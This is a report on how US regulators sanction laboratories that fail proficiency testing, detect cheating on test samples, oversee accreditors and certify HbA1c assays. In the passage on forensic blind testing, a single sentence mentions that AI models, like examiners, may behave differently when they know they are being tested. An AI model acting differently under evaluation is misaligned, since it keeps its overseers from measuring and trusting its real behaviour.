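Publicity adds to the pressure on laboratories. CMS can require a laboratory to hand over its client list, and can then write to those clients about the problem. It also notifies the public of every principal sanction and publishes a registry of sanctioned laboratories each year.

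### What an appeal delays

A laboratory has 60 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. It can then appeal to the Departmental Appeals Board, and to a federal appeals court if the case involves a fine or the certificate. It cannot contest CMS's choice of alternative sanction, the daily rate of a fine, or a finding of immediate jeopardy.

An appeal normally keeps the certificate in force until the judge decides. CMS can suspend or limit a certificate earlier if there is immediate jeopardy, or if the laboratory refuses an inspection or a reasonable request for information, but it must always wait for the judge's decision before revoking one. CMS can, however, cut off Medicare payments while the appeal is pending.

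The Department of Health and Human Services' *Southfield Medical Clinic v. Health Care Financing Administration* (2000) shows the gap this creates. An employee of a Michigan laboratory had averaged its PT results with those of another laboratory. The agency sent its notice on August 31, 1999, and cancelled Medicare approval from September 20, but the revocation came only with the judge's decision on May 9, 2000. For more than seven months, the laboratory could keep testing patients as long as Medicare didn't pay.

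The delay protects laboratories from mistakes by the agency, which matters when the penalty could close a business. But patients risk being harmed by inaccurate results in the meantime, and losing Medicare money puts little pressure on a laboratory with few Medicare patients.

### Why CMS can stop a single test

Each analyte has its own PT score, so CMS can limit the certificate for the failed test alone, and Medicare approval narrows accordingly. Accrediting organizations do much the same by ordering the laboratories they inspect to "cease testing" for the analyte they failed.

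CMS's *CLIA Annual Laboratory Registry Overview*, which covers sanctions in 2025, shows how narrow these orders can be. COLA, an accreditor that inspects many doctors' office laboratories, told a practice in Pike Road, Alabama, to stop measuring carbon dioxide and one in Los Angeles to stop measuring iron. In October it stopped a Florida clinic from measuring LDL cholesterol, less than 10 months after LDL was added to the federal proficiency testing list.

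A narrow sanction is easier to use than a drastic one. If CMS could only close laboratories, it would have to weigh one bad HbA1c result against the loss of every other test, and a small town may have no other laboratory nearby. The owner would also have a strong reason to contest the closure. Stopping HbA1c testing costs the laboratory the income from one test, and doctors can send those samples elsewhere. Unlike a fine, it also ends the harm directly. The evidence is simple too, since the scores show which test failed and when.

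Acting on one test at a time can miss a cause that several failures share. In January 2025 COLA stopped a medical center in Hoopa, California, from running 20 different tests, including glucose and potassium. So many failures at once suggest a broader problem, such as a faulty analyzer or missed proficiency testing events.

### How often sanctions happen

GAO reported that CMS imposed sanctions on 501 laboratories from 1998 through 2004, or about 72 a year. More than 9,000 laboratories had sanctions proposed against them in that period, so fewer than 6 percent of the proposals led to a sanction. These figures cover all kinds of violations, not just PT failures. GAO also identified 274 laboratories that had the same condition-level deficiency in consecutive inspections, of which CMS sanctioned 30.

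Failing PT was much more common than being sanctioned for anything. According to CMS, about 7 percent of laboratories had a PT failure in 2003. If that share applied to all of the roughly 36,000 laboratories subject to PT, about 2,500 had a failure that year.

The 2025 registry gives a more recent picture of federal action.

| Federal sanctions in 2025 | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Any principal sanction, for any reason | 75 |
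| Certificate limited for unsuccessful PT | 48 |
| Certificate suspended or revoked for unsuccessful PT | 0 |
| Only alternative sanctions, for unsuccessful PT | 8 |
| Fined for unsuccessful PT | 0 |
| Fined for improperly referring PT samples to another laboratory | 9 |

Federal sanctions for unsuccessful PT fell on 56 laboratories, fewer than two in every thousand required to take part, but PT failures accounted for almost two-thirds of the principal sanctions. CMS combined each of the 48 certificate limits with a directed plan of correction and a suspension of Medicare payments. GAO had complained in 2006 that CMS seldom used alternative sanctions, so this looks like a change in practice. CMS reserved fines for laboratories that broke the rules on handling PT samples.

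The federal figures leave out most of what accreditors do. GAO reported that COLA alone stopped about 217 laboratories a year from running particular tests after they failed PT, about three times as many as CMS sanctioned for all reasons. Accreditors still seem to act more often than CMS. In the states from Alabama through Missouri alphabetically, the 2025 registry lists 55 laboratories that accreditors stopped from running at least one test after PT failures, while CMS limited 24 certificates there for the same reason.

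COLA issued orders to 37 of those 55 laboratories. Unless it was far more active in the remaining states, it now stops many fewer than 217 laboratories a year. Laboratories may have improved, and some of the weaker ones may have switched to waived tests or left COLA. None of the 55 had to stop HbA1c testing. That fits the calculation that even a badly biased laboratory will usually pass, but 2025 was also the first year HbA1c counted.

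### A weak lever or a threat that works

CMS told GAO that most laboratories correct the fault during the grace period, before a proposed sanction takes effect. That plausibly explains most of the 9,000 cases. Fixing a calibration problem usually costs less than losing a test or Medicare payments, so a laboratory that believes the threat has good reason to act. On this view, a low number of sanctions is a sign that the threat is working.

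But the number would be the same if CMS accepted corrections too easily. The rules allow a laboratory to submit a "credible allegation of compliance", a statement or documents showing that it has solved the problem, and the inspecting agency can accept this without another visit. A problem corrected only on paper would therefore look the same in GAO's count as one corrected in practice.

The 274 repeat offenders are a better test, because whatever threat they had faced had not kept them in compliance. CMS left 244 of them, about nine in ten, without sanctions. It objected that two violations of the same condition may have different causes, which is partly fair because the conditions are broad. But that is unlikely to explain why so many went unsanctioned, and GAO noted that CMS generally imposes immediate sanctions on nursing homes with serious deficiencies in consecutive inspections. GAO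 concluded that laboratories may not be motivated to comply "without the threat of real consequences", and that seems right for this group.

The threat is more credible for PT failures than for CLIA violations in general. An inspector may hesitate to call a problem serious, and GAO found that some inspectors saw their job as teaching instead of regulating. Inspectors have less room for leniency with a PT score, because they don't determine it. The penalty is also small enough to use, as the accreditors' orders show. The threat probably works on most laboratories that fail PT, and the small number of lost certificates is not good evidence that it doesn't.

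The follow-up is harder to defend. Of the 48 laboratories whose certificates CMS limited for unsuccessful PT in 2025, 18 had the limit lifted, according to the registry. The rules set a minimum of six months from the date of the limitation, but all 18 were back in compliance sooner, half within about six weeks and two on the same day. The registry does not record why. Some laboratories may have stopped the test before the limit took effect, and CMS may have counted that time. But regular PT events are about four months apart, so a laboratory that came back within six weeks could not have passed two new ones in that time.

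## Catching cheating laboratories and lenient accreditors

A laboratory that keeps failing PT for HbA1c may find it cheaper to cheat than to replace its analyzer. It can take more care over the PT samples than over patients' blood, or get the answers from another laboratory. CMS tries to prevent this with rules on how staff handle the samples, and it depends on inspectors to find violations. Many of those inspectors work for private accrediting organizations that the laboratories choose, so CMS has to check the inspectors too.

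### What each handling rule prevents

Each of the rules for handling PT samples in the eCFR blocks a different way of getting an undeserved score.

| Duty | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The usual staff run the samples with the regular workload | Giving the samples to the best technician or setting aside a quiet hour for them |
| Staff run each sample as many times as they would a patient's | Averaging repeats to reduce imprecision |
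| Staff use the laboratory's routine method | Using a better instrument than patients get |
| No one discusses results with another laboratory before the deadline, even one under the same owner | Comparing answers and correcting the odd one out |
| The laboratory does not send samples elsewhere | Taking credit for another laboratory's accuracy |
| A laboratory that receives another's PT sample tells CMS | Quiet help from a friendly laboratory |
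| The analyst and the director sign a statement, and staff document every step | Leaving inspectors with nothing to check |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Enrollment and testing of samples* requires the laboratory to keep the signed statement and the other records for at least two years, which is roughly the time between inspections.

Without the rule on repeats, an imprecise laboratory could pass nearly every event by averaging. Suppose a laboratory's HbA1c results have no bias but a CV of 6 percent, which is very poor. A single result falls within the 8 percent limit about 82 percent of the time, so the laboratory passes about 77 percent of events. If staff test each PT sample four times and report the average, the CV of the reported result falls to 3 percent, provided the errors are independent. The laboratory then passes more than 99 percent of events, while its patients still get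 single results with a CV of 6 percent.

A laboratory whose results all run 6 percent high would gain from referral, which means sending the samples to another laboratory, but not from repeating the test. If a competitor with an accurate analyzer gets 7.0 where the first laboratory would have reported 7.42, the first laboratory can hide its bias completely by reporting 7.0.

Laboratories must treat proficiency testing (PT) samples like patient specimens but must not refer them to another laboratory, and these two rules can conflict. Some laboratories routinely send certain specimens elsewhere for confirmation, for example after a positive screening test, and staff who do the same with a PT sample break the ban on referral. Under the current rules, staff must follow their usual procedure but stop before sending the sample out.

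### Why automatic revocation was too blunt

Until Congress changed the law in 2012, a laboratory that intentionally referred a PT sample was supposed to lose its certificate for at least a year, and its owner faced the usual two-year ban on running any laboratory. *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban* (2015), from the trade publisher G2 Intelligence, explains that CMS interpreted "intentionally" as general intent, meaning only that someone meant to send the sample. It therefore made no difference whether a technician sent the sample out under a standing procedure or to copy the answer.

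Laboratories that challenged this approach had little success. An index of hearing decisions from CMS (2022) lists *Primary Care Medical Group v. HCFA*, an intentional-referral case that the agency won in October 1996. A Florida laboratory argued that it had not reported the other laboratory's results as its own. The judge held that a deliberate referral is intentional, regardless of the laboratory's motive.

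The penalty was indiscriminate and expensive. CMS estimated that revocation had cost laboratories an average of $578,000 each. The ban on owners also threatened large health systems, because a mistake at one site could affect every laboratory in the network.

Officials did not always impose the penalty, either. GAO examined three laboratories that COLA had caught referring PT samples but CMS had not sanctioned. They had been allowed to keep testing because they had begun to correct the problem, although the statute appeared to require revocation. CMS did sanction a fourth laboratory for cheating, but that laboratory kept testing for almost two years after losing its accreditation. A natural explanation is that officials thought revocation was too harsh, though GAO does not say whether they did. If they did, the severity of the penalty made it less of a deterrent.

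The Taking Essential Steps for Testing (TEST) Act of 2012 allowed CMS to use milder sanctions for intentional referral. In May 2014, CMS issued a rule that sorts violations into three categories.

| What the laboratory did | What CMS does |
|---|---|
| Reported another laboratory's results as its own, or referred samples for a second time within two inspection cycles | Revokes the certificate for at least a year, bans the owner and operator for at least a year, and may impose a fine |
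| Received another laboratory's results before the deadline but reported its own | Suspends or limits the certificate for less than a year, imposes a fine and orders corrections that include staff training |
| Sent samples out but received no results before the deadline | Imposes a fine and orders corrections that include staff training |

For a first referral, the penalty depends on how far the other laboratory's answers could have affected the score. A laboratory in the middle category might have checked its results against the other laboratory's, even if it didn't copy them. The Florida laboratory would probably belong there if its account was accurate and it had no earlier referral. G2 Intelligence's example of the mildest category is a courier who picks up PT samples along with patients' specimens. The staff notice the samples are missing, call the other laboratory and ask it to throw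 them away.

A suspension also does less damage than a revocation. It usually applies to one laboratory instead of all those with the same owner. The owner typically brings in another operator to run the laboratory under that operator's certificate, so patients can still get their tests. Even after a revocation, CMS can exempt an owner's other laboratories from the ban if patients would not be at risk and those laboratories took no part in the referral. It cannot exempt a laboratory that received a PT sample and failed to report it promptly.

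If a laboratory sends a sample out for confirmation under a proper written procedure, CMS now treats the first such referral as improper instead of intentional, and the laboratory keeps its certificate. A second referral for any reason within two inspection cycles, or about four years, puts the laboratory in the most serious category.

CMS expected the change to help about six laboratories a year by cutting their average cost from $578,000 to $150,000. A penalty of that size is still a serious deterrent for a small practice, and CMS seems more likely to use it, given that it imposed nine fines for referral in 2025.

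### How rarely laboratories are caught

From 1993 through 2006, CMS imposed principal sanctions on 78 laboratories for referring PT samples or discussing results, according to *Laboratory Sanctions for Proficiency Testing Sample Referral and Result Communication*, a review of the agency's annual registries. An average of about 46,000 laboratories should have been taking part in PT, so CMS sanctioned roughly one in 8,000 each year.

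Either few laboratories cheat or CMS catches few of those that do. The second is at least partly true, because no outsider watches staff test the samples. G2 Intelligence describes the system as relying largely on honor.

CMS has to rely on indirect evidence, such as results that match too closely, because two laboratories measuring the same sample should differ a little. Paperwork can also be evidence, though it can be ambiguous. A decision by the Department of Health and Human Services describes a dispute that began in 1999, in which CMS accused a laboratory of referring PT samples or collaborating on them. The laboratory answered that CMS had misunderstood how it dated its worksheets.

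Employees are often better placed than inspectors to know what happened. GAO describes a Maryland hospital laboratory that concealed information from inspectors. A complaint led the inspectors to discover that staff had not calibrated the testing equipment properly. One worker there told Congress in 2004 that she and her colleagues had feared losing their jobs for complaining.

In October 2004, CAP began requiring its laboratories to display a poster explaining how to file a complaint, and complaints rose from an average of 11 a month to 22. CAP substantiated 70 complaints in 2004, up from 40 in 2003, even though the requirement applied for only the last three months of that year. At the time of GAO's report, no federal law specifically protected whistleblowers in CLIA laboratories.

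### Results on disguised samples

A more direct check for special treatment of PT samples is to send laboratories the same material twice, once labeled as a test and once disguised as a patient's specimen. *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) did this with up to 42 certified laboratories that measured lead in blood.

The blood came from as many as 72 batches prepared by state laboratories in New York and Wisconsin. The laboratories being tested received some samples openly through a PT program and others disguised as routine specimens. The researchers graded both sets against the CLIA limit then in force, which was 4 micrograms per deciliter or 10 percent, whichever was greater. For a target of 10 micrograms per deciliter, any result from 6 to 14 was acceptable.

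The laboratories missed this generous limit on 4.5 percent of the declared samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones. If the misses had been spread randomly, laboratories would have failed about 2 percent of five-sample events at the first rate and about 22 percent at the second. Misses tend to cluster in weaker laboratories, so the real gap between the two failure rates was probably smaller.

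The first phase of the study had results for 22 individual laboratories:

- 13 showed a statistically significant difference between declared and disguised samples.
- 7 scored below the 80 percent pass mark on disguised samples but above it on declared ones.
- 2 of those 7 had discrepancies large enough to call for further investigation.

Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories make a special effort on declared samples, but that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect overall PT performance. That conclusion seems too relaxed, because more than half of the laboratories with a significant difference fell below the pass mark when they did not know they were being tested. Some may have been only slightly below it, but a regulator that looked only at the declared samples would have missed all seven of these laboratories.

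Special effort may not explain the whole gap. A disguised sample goes through reception, labeling and reporting like any other specimen, so it can be subject to clerical errors that a PT sample with its own forms might avoid. This is a reason to use disguised samples, since clerical errors harm patients too.

Forensic laboratories have the same problem. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that declared tests differ from real casework in packaging and paperwork, and that examiners, like AI models, may behave differently when they know they are being tested. The National Academy of Sciences recommended blind testing for forensic laboratories in 2009.

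*Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes three years of CDC surveys that used mailed, on-site and blind tests, so disguised testing predates CLIA 1988. In the on-site surveys, trained staff visited laboratories that had done badly on mailed samples and used carefully checked material to find the source of the errors, which a PT score alone can't reveal.

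CLIA still relies on declared samples, probably because disguised ones take much more work. Someone has to invent a patient, find a doctor willing to order the test, and supply material that passes for a fresh specimen, which rules out freeze-dried vials. But it can be done. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988), 50 commercial laboratories volunteered to receive both declared and disguised urine samples, some with drugs at levels typical of casual use and others with none.

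The Houston Forensic Science Center routinely runs disguised samples in six areas, including toxicology, firearms and digital evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff first studied how each section receives evidence, so that the invented cases would look real. The program is in addition to the declared tests the center needs for accreditation. Because the center runs the program itself, it checks the staff and their procedures but not the management.

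A regulator wouldn't have to disguise every sample. Parsons and colleagues suggested that occasional disguised samples might discourage laboratories from taking extra care with declared ones, though their study did not test this. The idea seems plausible, since a laboratory that doesn't know which specimen is the test can only prepare by treating them all well.

### How CMS approves an accreditor

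A laboratory with private accreditation avoids routine government inspections, although it must still pass proficiency testing. A lenient accreditor could therefore approve many poor laboratories.

An accreditor seeking approval submits a point-by-point comparison of its requirements with CLIA's, and CMS judges the requirements as a whole. The accreditor must also describe how often it inspects, how it trains its inspectors and what it does when a laboratory fails PT, and show that it has enough staff and money. CMS can visit its offices before deciding, and approval lasts up to six years. Once approved, the accreditor must tell CMS within 30 days when it acts against a laboratory, or within 10 days if it finds immediate jeopardy.

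CMS has not always kept to this schedule. GAO found that CMS completed its reviews of three accreditors and Washington State's program an average of about 40 months late. The accreditors kept operating in the meantime without proper approval. In January 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, made major changes to its laboratory requirements. CMS approved the changes six months later but did not start an in-depth review until early 2005, when it found several critical areas where the new requirements were weaker than CLIA's.

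CMS blamed a shortage of staff. The CLIA program had about 21 positions, down from a peak of 29, but it also had about $70 million in unspent laboratory fees. It could not use the money to hire because it was part of a larger CMS office whose staff numbers were capped. A regulator funded by fees therefore also needs permission to spend them on hiring.

### The 20 percent threshold

Between approvals, CMS checks accreditors through validation inspections, in which state inspectors visit a sample of accredited laboratories to see whether the accreditor missed anything serious. In the period GAO studied, CMS aimed to validate 5 percent of the laboratories that accreditors inspected each year. To fund these inspections, every accredited laboratory pays a fee equal to 5 percent of the cost of inspecting a similar nonaccredited laboratory.

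CMS summarizes the results in a "rate of disparity". This is the percentage of validation inspections that find a condition-level deficiency the accreditor missed, if it is reasonable to conclude that the deficiency was there at the time of the accreditor's visit. The eCFR gives an example:

1. Inspectors carry out 200 validation inspections and find condition-level deficiencies at 60 laboratories.
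2. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies at 22 of the 60.
3. CMS concludes that the accreditor missed the deficiencies at the other 38.
4. The rate of disparity is 38 divided by 200, or 19 percent.

A rate of 20 percent or more triggers a review of the accreditor, so this accreditor narrowly avoids one. But it missed the problems at 38 of the 60 deficient laboratories, or 63 percent. Its rate is only 19 percent because the calculation also counts the 140 laboratories that had no serious problems.

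This makes the threshold very hard to reach when few laboratories have serious deficiencies. If 15 percent of an accreditor's laboratories had them, the accreditor could miss every one and its rate would still be only 15 percent. The rate is useful for showing how often an accredited laboratory has a serious undetected problem, but it is a poor measure of how well the accreditor inspects.

The rates GAO reported were far below the threshold. From fiscal years 1999 through 2003, state inspectors found condition-level deficiencies that accreditors had missed in 64 of 1,371 validation reviews, or 4.7 percent. The highest annual rate was 6.4 percent. These figures combine all the accreditors, so one could have done much worse than the average.

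They also depend on how strict the state inspectors were. In 2004 the share of laboratories that states cited for condition-level deficiencies in their own inspections ranged from zero in six states to about 25 percent in South Carolina. Some of this difference came from how inspectors worked. Officials in one state told GAO that their inspectors preferred to cite several lesser deficiencies instead of one serious one. An inspector who avoids serious citations will report few serious deficiencies that an accreditor missed.

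CMS can also review an accreditor at any rate of disparity if the inspections suggest widespread or systematic problems. After a review, it can put the accreditor on probation for up to a year and withdraw approval if the accreditor doesn't improve. After a withdrawal, laboratories normally have 60 days before their certificates of accreditation lapse. If patients are in immediate jeopardy, CMS can withdraw approval at once.

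### Joint checks find almost nothing

Federal inspectors also check the state agencies, either by inspecting a laboratory separately or by joining the state's visit. GAO compared the results for fiscal years 1999 through 2003.

| Type of check on state inspectors | Reviews | Reviews that found missed condition-level deficiencies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 274 | 13 | 4.7% |
| Joint | 826 | 1 | 0.1% |

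If joint checks had found missed deficiencies as often as independent ones, they would have found about 39 instead of one. State inspectors may have worked more carefully with a federal colleague present, much as laboratories take more care over declared samples. The two teams could also discuss their findings during the visit, and a deficiency that one points out to the other no longer counts as missed. In either case, a joint check does not show how well a state inspects on its own.

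Three-quarters of the checks were joint visits. CMS defended these as a way to train inspectors and share good practice, which they may well be. Coverage was also uneven. Michigan and Washington, D.C., had no checks of either kind in four of the five years.

GAO made a similar argument about accreditors, but with weaker evidence. Of the 64 reviews that found missed deficiencies, 58 were independent and six were joint. CMS could not say how many of the 1,371 total reviews were joint, so these counts don't show how often each type found missed deficiencies. CAP put its share of joint reviews at 11 percent and COLA at 9 percent in slightly later years, while the Joint Commission estimated 33 percent. If the overall share was close to 10 percent, joint reviews found missed deficiencies about as often as independent ones did.

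Advance notice can also distort an inspection. GAO reported that COLA gave laboratories 12 weeks' notice and that CAP gave an average of seven weeks in 2004, although CMS limited the states to two weeks. In 2006 CAP and the Joint Commission switched to unannounced inspections for most hospital laboratories. Doctors' offices have a better case for some warning, though hardly for 12 weeks, because they keep irregular hours and an inspector may find no one there.

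### Laboratories that inspect one another

CAP's inspectors are mainly volunteers from other laboratories that it accredits. Each laboratory must inspect another of similar size and type at least once every two years to keep its own accreditation. The team leader is usually a pathologist who directs a laboratory in the same community, and the team members are usually that pathologist's employees.

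GAO saw several problems with this arrangement. Until April 2006, CAP's policy did not stop competitors from inspecting each other or team members from seeking business from a laboratory they had just inspected. A team leader could also downgrade a deficiency to a recommendation, which does not appear in the inspection report, and team members might hesitate to contradict their boss. Inspectors who expect a similar visit to their own laboratory also have a reason to be lenient.

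Volunteers also had less practice than professional inspectors, doing about one inspection a year compared with 30 to 200 for full-time staff at other organizations. Two-thirds of the volunteers who had recently inspected a laboratory had received no formal training in the previous three to five years.

CAP's volunteer inspectors run laboratories themselves, so they know the work and may spot problems that a full-time inspector would overlook. GAO described their conflict of interest as one of appearance and did not show that they missed more than paid inspectors did. In response, CAP planned to require training, assign teams centrally, send independent teams for repeat inspections, and stop telling laboratories in advance who would inspect them.

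Even a strict accreditor can only withdraw its own accreditation, and any further action is up to CMS. CMS sanctioned nine of the 81 laboratories that lost their accreditation from 1998 through 2004. About half of the 81 were still doing moderate- or high-complexity testing when GAO asked, and CMS officials could not describe what their regional offices had done about them.

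## Putting accuracy requirements on the assay manufacturer

Sanctioning laboratories is a slow way to correct an error that comes from the assay, and testing the assay itself is more direct. Manufacturers of HbA1c assays first had them tested voluntarily through NGSP, the US standardization program. FDA then made yearly certification a condition of selling an HbA1c assay for diagnosing diabetes.

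### How NGSP certifies an assay

NGSP measures every assay against the method used in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a US study that in 1993 linked HbA1c to the risk of complications. Doctors base treatment targets on that trial, so they need today's results to be comparable with the trial's. One central laboratory still runs the original method. As of 2025, ten secondary reference laboratories compare their results with the central laboratory's every month and certify the assays.

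The procedure has four steps, which NGSP (2024) sets out in its information packet for manufacturers:

1. The manufacturer or the reference laboratory collects 40 patient samples, with set shares in four bands from 5 to 10 percent HbA1c.
2. The manufacturer measures each sample once, spreading the work over at least five days. It uses the same lots of reagents and calibrators (the materials used for calibration) throughout.
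3. The reference laboratory measures each sample twice and takes the average.
4. Both send their results straight to NGSP, which counts how many of the manufacturer's results are within 5 percent of the reference laboratory's average. The assay passes if at least 36 are.

The certificate lasts a year and lists the lots tested. According to NGSP's *Obtaining Certification*, the basic fee is $4,500, which is trivial for a company that sells analyzers to hospitals.

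A manufacturer that fails must find the cause, correct it and explain how the correction will reach customers who already own the product. If it fails a second time, NGSP will not accept another attempt until a year after the notice of failure.

### Tighter limits since 2012

The certificate used to be much easier to get. Westgard (2011) complained in *The Quality of Diabetes Testing 2011* that NGSP allowed a difference of 0.75 percentage points, or 10.7 percent of a result of 7.0. NGSP has tightened the criterion three times since then. The last column of the table assumes an assay with a 3 percent bias, a CV of 2 percent and normally distributed errors.

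| In force from | Results needed | Chance that the assay passes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | 37 of 40 within 7% | 99% |
| January 2014 | 37 of 40 within 6% | 72% |
| January 2019 | 36 of 40 within 5% | 22% |

The first of these criteria came from a calculation by Curtis Parvin, a statistician at the manufacturer Bio-Rad. He worked out how many of the 40 results would have to be acceptable for certification to be about as hard to pass as CAP's proficiency testing. The 2014 change followed CAP's move to 6 percent. In 2019 NGSP set a stricter limit than CAP, which still uses 6 percent for accreditation.

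Manufacturers failed more often after the limit fell to 6 percent. According to NGSP's 2014 minutes, 7.9 percent of their attempts failed in the first half of 2013, before the change, and 15.5 percent failed in the first half of 2014, after it. About 130 methods were certified at the time, so the number of failures probably rose from around five to around ten, and chance may explain part of the increase.

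### From a voluntary certificate to a condition of sale

FDA had little power to require most HbA1c assays to be accurate. It clears many devices through premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Alberto Gutierrez of FDA told manufacturers in 2015 that the older product could be decades old, so a new HbA1c assay did not have to be much better than its predecessors.

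Doctors first used HbA1c to monitor people already known to have diabetes. Then an international expert committee recommended it for diagnosis as well, with a cutoff of 6.5 percent. According to the minutes of NGSP's 2015 forum, Gutierrez explained that diagnosis was a new intended use, so FDA could write stricter requirements instead of relying on equivalence.

The first product to go through was a Roche assay. US law automatically puts a new type of device in class III, the most heavily regulated class. In March 2013 Roche asked FDA to move its assay to class II, and FDA agreed that May, subject to "special controls" that apply to every later product of the same type. FDA published these controls in the Federal Register in August 2014, in *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices; Classification of Hemoglobin A1c* (2014), and they are now codified at 21 CFR 862.1373.

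| Requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Verification by a standardization organization that FDA accepts | Before sale and every year |
| Precision tests at four HbA1c levels, over at least 20 days, with three lots and three instruments where applicable | Before sale |
| Comparison with a standardized method on at least 120 samples, showing little or no bias | Before sale |
| Total error of at most 6 percent | Before sale |
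| Little or no interference from common hemoglobin variants | Before sale |
| A boxed warning about any interference from rarer variants | In all labeling |

Total error combines bias and imprecision. The order gives no formula for it, but a common one adds the bias to about twice the CV. By that formula, an assay with a 2 percent bias and a 2 percent CV is at the limit.

The yearly verification is the only performance test in the list that a manufacturer must repeat. FDA left its content to the standardization organization, so when NGSP narrowed its limit to 5 percent in 2019, companies that relied on its certificate faced a stricter test without any change to the federal rule. CMS, by contrast, took until 2022 to revise many proficiency testing limits from 1992. The drawback is that a private committee that includes manufacturers' representatives now sets part of a legal requirement.

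### Which products the rule covers

The rule covers assays sold to help diagnose diabetes or identify people at risk of it. An assay that FDA cleared only for monitoring is exempt unless its maker seeks the diagnostic claim. By July 2015, FDA had cleared seven devices for diagnosis, while NGSP had certified about 150 methods worldwide. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 21* (2026).

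The label's distinction between monitoring and diagnosis is less clear in clinical practice. David Sacks, NGSP's chair, said in 2014 that doctors were using HbA1c for diagnosis whether or not the assay had a diagnostic claim. Gutierrez acknowledged that some waived devices cleared for monitoring were unsuitable for diagnosis, and said he did not think anyone knew how many desktop HbA1c devices waived laboratories were using.

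CLIA offers a partial remedy. When hospitals began using glucose meters on kinds of patients for whom FDA had not cleared the devices, CMS reminded the hospitals that such off-label use turns a waived test into a high-complexity one, with much stricter staffing rules and mandatory PT. Gutierrez thought FDA could probably get CMS to issue a similar memo for HbA1c. The burden would then fall on the doctor's office, although the manufacturer chose not to seek the claim.

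Buyers extend the rule's reach beyond the United States. A Roche representative told NGSP's committee in 2014 that customers in Asia were asking for assays with the US diagnostic claim, and that some customers wanted a copy of the certificate.

### When a certificate lapses

Gutierrez said that a manufacturer that fails its annual recertification is out of compliance and has to stop marketing the device. More generally, FDA can inspect device makers, send them warning letters, issue public safety warnings and refer serious violations for prosecution. Gutierrez gave no example of an HbA1c assay that had left the market because its certificate lapsed.

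FDA depends partly on manufacturers to report their own failures. When Sacks asked in 2014 who would tell FDA if a product on the market failed twice, the manufacturers' representatives said the company was legally required to. NGSP also publishes a list of certified methods, so FDA or a competitor could notice if a product disappeared from it.

The penalty is far harsher than stopping one laboratory from running one test. A manufacturer that fails twice could lose US sales for diagnostic use for most of a year, and its customers might have to replace their analyzers. In 2024, Monica Swenson of Abbott, a manufacturer, raised the related concern that a company needs time to investigate a failure, document the correction and try again before its current certificate expires. Randie Little, NGSP's coordinator, pointed out that companies can guard against running out of time by submitting data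 a few months early.

### What certification catches that proficiency testing misses

Certification is much better than PT at detecting a moderate bias in a product. Suppose an assay reads 2 percent high with a CV of 2 percent, its errors are normally distributed and independent, and the reference laboratory's averages are exactly right. The upper limit of 5 percent is then 1.5 standard deviations above the assay's average, and a single result misses one of the limits with probability *q* = 0.067. The assay passes if it misses on no more than four of the 40 samples:

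P(pass) = Σ C(40, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0 to 4

= 0.062 + 0.179 + 0.251 + 0.228 + 0.152 = 0.872

So the assay passes about 87 percent of the time. With a bias of 4 percent, *q* rises to 0.309. The assay then misses on about 12 of the 40 samples on average, and its chance of passing falls to 0.2 percent.

The table compares this with a laboratory that uses the same assay and takes part in one PT event of five samples, graded against a reference value.

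| Assay's bias | Passes NGSP certification | Laboratory passes PT, 8% limit | Laboratory passes PT, 6% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 3% | 22% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 4% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 6% | Practically never | 82% | 19% |

A laboratory whose assay reads 4 percent high will almost never fail under the federal limit, but the assay's manufacturer would almost never get it certified. The main reason is that certification has a narrower limit, but the number of samples also helps, because an assay with a consistent error is unlikely to pass by luck across 40 results. If the PT program grades by peer group, it won't detect a bias shared by the laboratories in that group.

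A 4 percent bias matters to patients near the cutoff. Someone whose true HbA1c is 6.3 would get a result of about 6.55 and could be diagnosed with diabetes.

These figures are for an assay that performs in customers' laboratories as it did during certification. PT has the advantage here because it tests the assay as laboratories store, calibrate and run it. NGSP warns that its certificate does not guarantee accuracy and precision for every user.

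The result also depends on the reference laboratory. In June 2024 the CV between NGSP's secondary reference laboratories was 1.1 percent, so it is not unusual for a laboratory to read 1 percent above or below the others. An assay that is 2 percent high passes more than 99 percent of the time against a laboratory that reads 1 percent high, but only 22 percent of the time against one that reads 1 percent low, because it then appears to be 3 percent high. A manufacturer can say which laboratory it prefers, and Little said that companies usually end up with one that uses the same type of method, which tends to reduce scatter. CAP's survey avoids much of this problem by averaging several reference laboratories' results.

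### Samples chosen in advance

Manufacturers know the range of the certification samples beforehand and may collect the samples themselves. They don't see the reference laboratory's results before they submit their own. But Erna Lenters-Westra, who runs a European reference laboratory, pointed out in 2024 that some makers of small desktop devices also have a good laboratory analyzer on site, and could use it to find out what the results should be.

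After a meeting in 2021, NGSP began asking the makers of these devices for raw data, which have always matched the submitted results. This rules out crude changes to the instrument readings before submission, but the makers could still have been selective about what they measured.

The mix of samples can also hide bias at high values, which affects the patients whose diabetes is least well controlled. Only eight of the 40 samples have values from 8.5 to 10 percent, and a manufacturer can miss on four samples and still pass. Suppose an assay is accurate up to 8.5 percent but reads 5 percent high above that, with a CV of 2 percent. It would miss on about half of the eight high samples and still have roughly a 53 percent chance of getting its certificate. If it read 5 percent high throughout, it would have practically no chance. Curt Rohlfing, Little's successor, said in 2025 that when manufacturers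 or laboratories have a problem with bias, it is almost always in the upper range.

NGSP also excludes blood with hemoglobin variants, inherited forms of hemoglobin that can distort the results of some assays. That makes sense for a test of calibration, and FDA requires separate data on common variants before it clears an assay for diagnosis. But CAP also leaves variants out of its graded samples, according to NGSP's 2025 minutes. If a manufacturer later changes a reagent in a way that affects results for people with a variant, neither the annual certificate nor PT is likely to reveal it.

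### One lot a year

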